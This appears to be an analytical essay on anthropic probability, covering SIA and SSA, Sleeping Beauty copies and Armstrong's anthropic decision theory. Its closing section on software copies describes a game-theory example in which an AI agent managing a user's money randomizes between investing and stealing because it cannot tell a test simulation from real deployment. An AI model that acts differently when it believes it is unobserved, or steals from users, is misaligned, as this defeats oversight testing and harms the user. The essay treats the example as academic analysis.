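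½q² + ½ × 2(1 − q)².

This is lowest when q = 2(1 − q), so q is 2/3, the SIA answer.

If you average, you treat the two Beauties exactly as you would two equally likely futures, giving half the weight to each. If you add, you treat them as two people, both of whom you want to be right. So on Armstrong's account, SSA equates copying with chance and SIA doesn't. If the lever's lesson that copying isn't a coin toss counts against either rule, it counts against SSA, though Armstrong accepts both. Someone might expect it to count against SIA instead, because under SIA more copies mean more probability.

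The calculations also explain a long-standing complaint about SSA, that its answers depend on the reference class (the set of observers you imagine being picked from). Suppose eight bystanders are in the building however the coin lands. If you add penalties, the bystanders contribute a fixed amount that Beauty can't change, so her best answer stays at 2/3. If you average them, Beauty is one of nine people with heads, and the two Beauties are two of ten with tails, so her best answer moves from 1/2 to 9/14. Armstrong's remedy is to exclude the bystanders by averaging only over linked estimates, those that come out the same because the same reasoning produces them.

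A commenter objected that all this concerned how to act, not what anyone will observe. You could bet as if a fair coin were biased 99 to 1 and still see about half heads. Armstrong replied that treating the coin as biased was a bad starting assumption, which would make both decisions and probabilities wrong. The commenter later suggested that someone whose memories of many such experiments matched SIA's probabilities to ten decimal places would have reason to adopt it. But different copies would have different memories. If every Beauty tossed her own coin in every round and split on tails, most of the resulting Beauties would remember about two-thirds tails, while the one who had been the original every time would remember about half.

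### Different questions

By January 2019 Armstrong had withdrawn his claim that anthropic probability is incoherent. In *Anthropic probabilities* he wrote, "Yes Virginia, anthropic probabilities exist", and added that different ones answer different questions. Armstrong (2021) spelled out the questions in *Anthropics*. The SIA answer is a proportion of all the people who might exist in your situation, weighted by how likely each is to exist. The SSA answer is the proportion within each possible world, averaged over the worlds. If Beauty always guesses tails, she is right in half of the experiments and in two-thirds of her guesses, and these figures do not conflict.

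He used this to respond to the Doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end soon because otherwise we would be unusually early humans. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with ten people in numbered rooms and one with a hundred, and you find yourself in room 7. Under SSA the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the small world, because the chance of being in room 7 is one in ten there and one in a hundred in the large world. Under SIA the odds are even, because each world has one person in room 7. Armstrong thinks the mistake in the Doomsday argument is to treat a proportion within worlds as the probability of being in one world rather than another.

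There are no duplicates in that example, because everyone can read a room number. Such cases led Armstrong to argue a month later that SIA is mostly ordinary updating on the fact that you exist. You update by multiplying each theory's prior probability by the chance it gives of someone exactly like you existing, then rescaling. For example, a sailor tosses a coin. On heads he has a child in either Amsterdam or Boston, chosen at random, and on tails he has one in each. You are his child in Boston. You were certain to exist on tails and had a half chance on heads, so the probability of tails is now 2/3. A stranger who picked Boston in advance, searched it and found you would also give tails 2/3. But if the sailor had picked one of his children at random to tell the stranger about, the stranger should stay at 1/2, because he would have heard about a child in one of the two cities either way.

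The 2018 attack on SIA therefore establishes much less than its title suggests. SIA is not paradoxical when nobody has an exact duplicate. When there are duplicates, each anthropic probability correctly answers its own question, but *Anthropic probabilities* concedes that the answer can change predictably when the number of copies changes. The attack is still right that none of these probabilities behaves like an ordinary credence that you can keep from one day to the next through a duplication.

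### The case for SIA

Many people reject SIA because of Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher example. In it, physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A follower of SIA tells them they don't need to run an experiment to decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is a trillion times as likely.

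Defenders of SIA can reply that the extra observers count only if you might be one of them. If they can all see that they aren't on Earth, they make no difference under SIA. But in that case they do affect the odds under SSA, provided they are in the reference class, shifting them by a trillion to one towards the theory with fewer observers. So switching to SSA doesn't get rid of the presumptuousness.

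SSA has even stranger consequences than SIA, which implies that a philosopher can learn about cosmology by reasoning alone. Suppose you are the only person alive, there is an even chance that hail will ruin your crops tomorrow, and you firmly resolve to create a million people if it does. Under SSA, you would be one of 1,000,001 people if it hails and the only person if it doesn't, so you should now be almost certain that it won't hail. SSA therefore implies that you can prevent hail by making a resolution. Under SIA, exactly one person is in your position either way, so the chance of hail stays at 1/2.

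To the objection about changing your mind on schedule, a defender of SIA will reply that Beauty learns something on waking. On Sunday she was sure that *some* waking like this would happen, but this particular waking might not have happened, and there are twice as many wakings if the coin lands tails. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* gives the same reply for five puzzles from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, one of them about duplication. In each, the answer that seems right breaks the rule that you should already believe what you expect to believe later, as long as nothing like a blow to the head comes in between. The essay argues that ordinary updating on evidence yields these answers if you reason about moments of a person's life instead of whole people. I find this more convincing as a description of how SIA works than as a reason to adopt it, since someone who prefers SSA will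 deny that "this waking" might not have happened.

### Armstrong's proof

By 2026 Armstrong too regarded SIA as the best anthropic probability available, but he had found a proof that no anthropic probability rule can be fully satisfactory. The proof uses the copying version of Sleeping Beauty and a condition he calls simple Bayes. Under this condition, once you know exactly who you are in each possible world, you should start from the ordinary probabilities and rule out only the worlds that contain nobody with your history.

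1. On Sunday there is one Beauty, so her credence in heads is 1/2.
2. On Tuesday, if she is in room 2, it is 0. If she is in room 1, it is 1/2, because both worlds contain someone who woke up and saw room 1.
3. Her Sunday credence should be the average of the two Tuesday credences, weighted by her chance of ending up in each room.
4. An average of 1/2 and 0 equals 1/2 only if room 2 has no chance at all, but she might well end up there.

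In August 2026 Armstrong published a shorter version, *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, which sets out where each rule fails. SIA fails between Sunday and Monday, when the copying happens. SSA usually fails on Tuesday, when Beauty in room 1 changes her probability to 2/3 although no copying has occurred since Monday. Armstrong prefers a rule that fails only at the duplication.

His critics used Bayes' rule. Learning "room 2" would prove tails, so learning "room 1" must be evidence for heads. Otherwise Beauty's credence in tails could rise but never fall. This seems right, and it rules out any view that keeps her credence at 1/2 both on Monday and on Tuesday in room 1. SIA survives because it gives tails 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 after she learns she is in room 1. But the critics' own solution was to give heads 1/2 on Monday and 2/3 in room 1, and the proof can't rule that out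 without assuming that the critics are wrong. Both SIA and the critics' solution also satisfy the axioms of probability on any single day. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024) argues that the standard axioms can describe the whole problem, using AI programs as the observers to avoid forgetfulness potions and duplication machines.

The same discussion includes a neat argument for SIA. Suppose the experimenters duplicate Beauty on heads as well, but destroy the duplicate in room 2 before it wakes. Waking now gives her information, since she might have been the one who didn't wake. It rules out one of four equally likely positions, so heads gets 1/3 without breaking any rule. It seems implausible that a body that never experienced anything could change the probabilities by lying in the next room for a while. If it can't, heads should get 1/3 in the original problem too.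 Armstrong said he agreed with this "about 75%".

He is more worried about infinity. People often use SIA to argue that the universe must be infinite, but SIA can't compare two worlds that each contain infinitely many copies of you. In *Anthropic reasoning has issues with infinite worlds*, he proposes replacing the number of observers with a measure of how widely your credence is spread over the kinds of observer you might be. That fixes most of the infinite cases, but you have to choose the kinds and when to start counting.

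The most practical defence of SIA came from a commenter on the August post, who showed that Beauty can lose money if she keeps her Sunday credence on Monday. All winnings and losses go to a fund that every copy cares about equally. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that loses $6 on heads and wins $7 on tails, and she accepts because her credence in heads is 1/2. The experimenters then copy the bookmaker along with her, and on Monday he offers each Beauty a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $4 on tails. If her credence is still 1/2, she accepts again. The fund then loses $1 whichever way the coin lands, because it loses $6 and gains $5 on heads, and gains $7 and loses $4 twice on tails. If she had moved to 1/3, she would have expected the second bet to lose $1 on average and turned it down.

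This assumes that each Beauty considers only the result of her own bet. If she remembers that her duplicate will answer as she does, she will see that tails costs the fund $8 and refuse the bet even with a credence of 1/2. Armstrong agreed with the commenter's calculations and took them as support for his old view that decision theory is more fundamental than probability.

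## How should copies decide without a probability of being each one?

Beauty's choices on the bookmaker's two bets depended as much on how she reasoned about her duplicate as on her credence in heads. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that copies can decide without using that credence. The paper revises the method he first worked out in 2011.

Armstrong first argues that the usual ways of fixing a probability don't settle on one here. Long-run frequencies support SSA if you count experiments and SIA if you count guesses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose credences break the rules of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Avoiding such bets requires you to update consistently, but it doesn't determine the probabilities you start with. Armstrong says that when a Dutch book argument does seem to favour SIA, it depends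 on an unstated assumption about how much each copy values the others. He doesn't trust intuition either, because the sense of self that makes us protect our future selves evolved in ancestors who were never duplicated.

People with different probabilities can also act alike. Suppose a coin toss leaves one Beauty on heads and two on tails, and a machine offers each of them a ticket that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. All the money goes to a cause they share. A causal decision theorist counts only the ticket she buys herself, while an evidential one also counts her duplicate's, because her duplicate will do the same. The most each should pay is:

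| | Counts only her own ticket | Counts her duplicate's too |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA (tails 2/3) | 2/3 | 4/5 |

If you see Beauty pay 60p, you can't tell which probability she assigns. The price in the bottom right corner is a mistake, because it counts the second copy twice, once in the probability and again in the winnings. At 75p a ticket, the cause would lose 12.5p per experiment on average.

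### The price of a ticket

Anthropic decision theory uses only what both sides accept: the coin's ordinary probability, Beauty's goal, and that identical copies make the same decision. If the copies buy a bet that pays 1 on tails at a price of x, one copy loses x on heads, and two copies gain 1 − x each on tails.

If Beauty adds up the copies' gains, the rule is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2,

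so she buys below 2/3. If she averages the gains within each world, it is worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x,

so she buys below 1/2.

The coin has a probability of 1/2 in both sums, and neither sum includes a probability of being in room 1. The prices differ only because the first sum values two winning copies at twice as much as one, while the second values them the same as one. Beauty should add her copies' winnings if she is raising money for a cause, since two winning tickets bring in twice the money, and average them if she wants her copies to be well off on average.

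If she also averages over eight bystanders who get no tickets, her limit rises to 9/14, the same as the credence she got from the scoring rule. In Armstrong's view, choosing the reference class that SSA needs means choosing whom you care about. Average utilitarians, who judge a world by its people's average well-being, face a similar problem because what they should do depends on which population they count.

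Gains can also multiply from one bet to the next. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) has Beauty bet to maximize the growth rate of her wealth, and concludes that her Sunday and waking strategies then agree and that no Dutch book can be made against her. The logarithms of the growth factors add, so a tails week counts twice, once for each bet, whichever day she calculates.

All of this reasoning about the ticket is from Sunday's point of view, and a copy who wakes on Monday might not see why she should follow Sunday's plan. Armstrong's first principle is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, provided that her later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. She could put money in escrow, for example, or make an effort to be a consistent person. That doesn't help when a machine creates one or two people from nothing, because they had no earlier self who could make a commitment.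 For this case he adds a second principle, that how a problem came about doesn't matter if the people, choices, odds and consequences are the same. Suppose Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offers to sell her memories back for just long enough to make her decision. She shouldn't buy them, because nothing in them would change her decision.

The last part of Armstrong's proposal links the copies' decisions, and he extends it to agents who aren't identical. His agent looks for a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how two decisions are related that comes true if both agents hold it. For two copies, "we will decide alike" qualifies but "we will decide oppositely" does not, because copies who both believe the second will still reason the same way and make the same choice. The agent accepts any such link with anyone who would do likewise, then maximizes expected utility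 using the ordinary probabilities.

Copies with slightly different preferences can still count on deciding alike in many cases. Suppose each copy has an even chance of liking the ticket's colour, which would make the ticket worth 5p more to it. The copies can still expect to make the same decision if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. If their preferences differ more, they have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Armstrong has no rule for this, and says the theory is incomplete without one.

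### Selfish copies

The messenger who only wanted to get out of the hole is harder to advise. Two selfish copies both think "everything to me", but they want different things, just as two nationalists who both say "my country, right or wrong" may be on opposite sides of a war. The first principle doesn't cover them, because it applies only when the later self shares the earlier self's preferences.

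Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. Suppose that on heads a machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal chances, and on tails it creates both. They are identical except for their names, which they don't know. Physical selfishness follows the body, so Sleeping Beauty cares nothing about a world that contains only Snow White. Psychological selfishness follows the mind, so in that world she cares about Snow White, who has exactly the same one. Buying the ticket is worth the following to her:

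| World | Chance | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physical column averages ½ − 3x/4, so she buys if x is below 2/3. The psychological column averages ½ − x, so she buys if x is below 1/2. To turn these averages into decisions, Armstrong needs a third principle, that agents who face the same linked choices with the same payoffs should choose alike. A causal decision theorist would object that one copy's purchase doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all gain from agreeing to follow the principle.

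In ordinary life the two kinds of selfishness lead to the same choices, so we can't tell from our habits which one we have, but in the hole they give the lever different values. To a physically selfish messenger the lever is worthless, because her body stays at the bottom, and she should try even a very bad rope. A psychologically selfish messenger has two successors, and the definition doesn't settle how much it is worth to her for one of them to get out. If each counts for half, the lever is worth 1/2, as before, but if she only wants some continuation of herself above ground, it is worth 1. So the 1/2 in the selfish messenger's sum can be how much she cares about the person outside, rather than her chance of being that person.

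In a comment on *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong argues that most selfishness is incoherent. If the copying process destroyed one of the two copies, it would merely transport the person, and her earlier self would value whichever copy survived. It therefore seems incoherent for the earlier self not to value both copies if both survive, and hence for the copies not to value each other.

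Neither inference is secure. You can want a successor, whichever it is, without wanting two, just as someone locked out of her house wants either of two spare keys but may have no use for the second. According to a bracketed correction after the argument, the copies need not value each other, only have the same preferences. Both might care only about copy A, for instance. Even the claim that they have the same preferences assumes that copying preserves whom a preference is about. If the messenger's preference is "everything to me", each copy will apply it to herself.

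One drawback is that ordinary selfishness is unstable once copying is possible, although an unstable preference can still be coherent. Armstrong remarks that the Monday Beauty might not give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday one could have three. A Sunday Beauty who cared equally about both would want her to, and would have good reason to make herself less selfish before the experiment began. *Where do selfish values come from?* discusses whether to freeze our selfish values, rewind them or keep an "irrational" decision theory. It reaches no conclusion, but suggests that selfishness may raise as many philosophical problems as altruism.

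dadadarren (2020) gives a more radical answer in *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*. Asked what to do when a choice depends on which observer you are, dadadarren replied that for simple self-interest "there is no rational choice to be made". On this view, the probability that *I* am the duplicate mixes two perspectives, because you need your own to pick out "I" and an outside one to treat all the copies as interchangeable. Copies who want the best for their group and all follow the same decision theory can choose rationally, but they use the probability that a randomly chosen member is a duplicate rather than the probability that "I" am. Another reader suggested giving the rival answers equal weight, which makes Beauty's credence in heads 5/12. This gives her a number to act on but doesn't clarify what it is a probability of.

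The tails ticket doesn't test this view, because both copies win or lose together. Suppose instead that the copies know the coin fell tails, and each can buy a ticket that pays £1 if she is in room 1. If they share a fund, they should buy below 50p, like the two blindfolded messengers. At a price of £x, a copy who cares only about herself gains £(1 − x) in room 1 and loses £x in room 2. If no random process put her in either room, ordinary probabilities don't apply to which result she will get. She can't use Armstrong's theory until she decides how much to care about the occupant of each room, and by then she is no longer simply selfish. Dadadarren therefore seems to be right about what follows if we refuse to assign a probability to being each copy. But this refusal also implies that a selfish copy has no reason to buy the ticket even for a penny, which is hard to believe.

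### What will I see?

Under *Anthropics and Fermi*, a commenter told Armstrong that his method could solve all problems "except the ones you care about". The commenter thought that people ultimately value which conscious experiences happen and in what proportions, and that if those proportions are a result of decision-making, it isn't clear what the decision-making is for. Armstrong replied that this returned to the same issue, since you still have to say whether two duplicates having the same experience counts as twice one experience, as one, or as something in between.

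This answers part of the objection. If nine copies will hear music and one will have toothache, the outside description already includes those proportions, and we can add or average to judge how bad such a world is. But a copy in the dark with nothing to decide may still wonder whether she will be the one with toothache. Armstrong points out that "I expect to see" and "I expect someone exactly identical to me to see" are hard to tell apart in these cases. The copy is asking what she herself will see, while a theory of decisions only needs to cover what someone identical to her will see.

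*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* develops the commenter's suggestion that memories of many experiments could decide between SIA and SSA. The post describes an updateless agent that starts by valuing its copies with an equal mix of the SSA and SIA methods, then plays a game many times with its memory intact. Copies whose memories are more likely under SSA end up acting on SSA, and those whose memories are more likely under SIA end up acting on SIA. Both kinds of copy exist at once, so the problem of conflicting memories remains.

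### Copies made of software

A developer can run the same program twice without giving it any way to distinguish the runs. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI agent that looks after a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3. The user first runs the agent in a simulation, and if it steals there, it never receives the real money and gets 0. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality. If it could, it would invest in the simulation and then steal the real money.

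Since it can't, its best plan is to randomize. If it invests with probability p, its expected payoff is

p × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3) = 3p − 2p².

This has a maximum of 9/8 at p = 3/4, compared with 1 for always investing. The calculation does not use a probability of being in the simulation.

An agent that does assign a probability to being each copy can arrive at the same plan. With p at 3/4, there are on average three real runs for every four simulated ones, so its SIA-style credence that it is being simulated is 4/7. In the simulation, investing is better than stealing by 1.5, because it leads to a real run worth 1.5 on average. In reality, investing is worse by 2. The expected gain from investing, 4/7 × 1.5, and the expected loss, 3/7 × 2, both equal 6/7, so the agent has no reason to depart from the plan.

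Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, for exact copies, a causal decision theorist with SIA-style credences can always accept whichever plan was best in advance. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the result to things that only resemble the agent, such as an unreliable prediction of what it will do. They assume that the agent can randomize, that all copies share a single payoff, that the copies' random choices are independent, and that the prediction changes smoothly as the agent's policy changes. If the prediction can jump, then in some cases no reasonable credences would let the agent accept the best advance plan.

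The result gives some support to dropping the probabilities, because the credences allow bad plans as well as good ones. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, they allow an agent to cooperate never, about 36% of the time or about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best possible and the 36% policy is the worst. To tell the policies apart, the agent has to compare whole plans in advance, as it would from the start under Armstrong's theory.

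*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging plans in advance for AI agents and teams, but allows that humans may care more about their current selves. The best plan can be very hard to find, however. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems, some of them about simulated agents, and a commercial solver that looks for the best plan succeeded only on tiny ones. The paper's faster methods look for a plan that no single change of action would improve. They weight each point where the agent might be by the agent's chance of reaching it, and these weights are SIA's credences before rescaling. So even someone who thinks the probability of being each copy is meaningless may still want to use these weights to compute a plan.

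These results also assume that every run wants the same payoff. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a selfish simulated agent in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. If the predictor works by simulating your thoughts, you might be the simulation. A selfish simulation will be terminated whatever it picks, so it should choose as if it were the real person. The reply is that its thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's, and if it doesn't care about someone so similar, it has no reason to care about its own future self, which will also differ slightly. This is close to Armstrong's transport argument and has a similar gap, because you can care about the person you will become without caring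 about someone who is merely similar to you.

Researchers can ask language models whether they regard their copies as themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares models that identify with different things. A model that identifies with its weights or its goal can exist in many places at once, while one that identifies with a single running instance can't. The researchers tell each model that an identical deployment is running elsewhere and ask whether it considers that deployment to be itself. They also ask it to approve its own replacement, either by a copy of itself or by a copy of an unrelated deployment. A model that regards its duplicate as another self should accept replacement by its own copy more readily.
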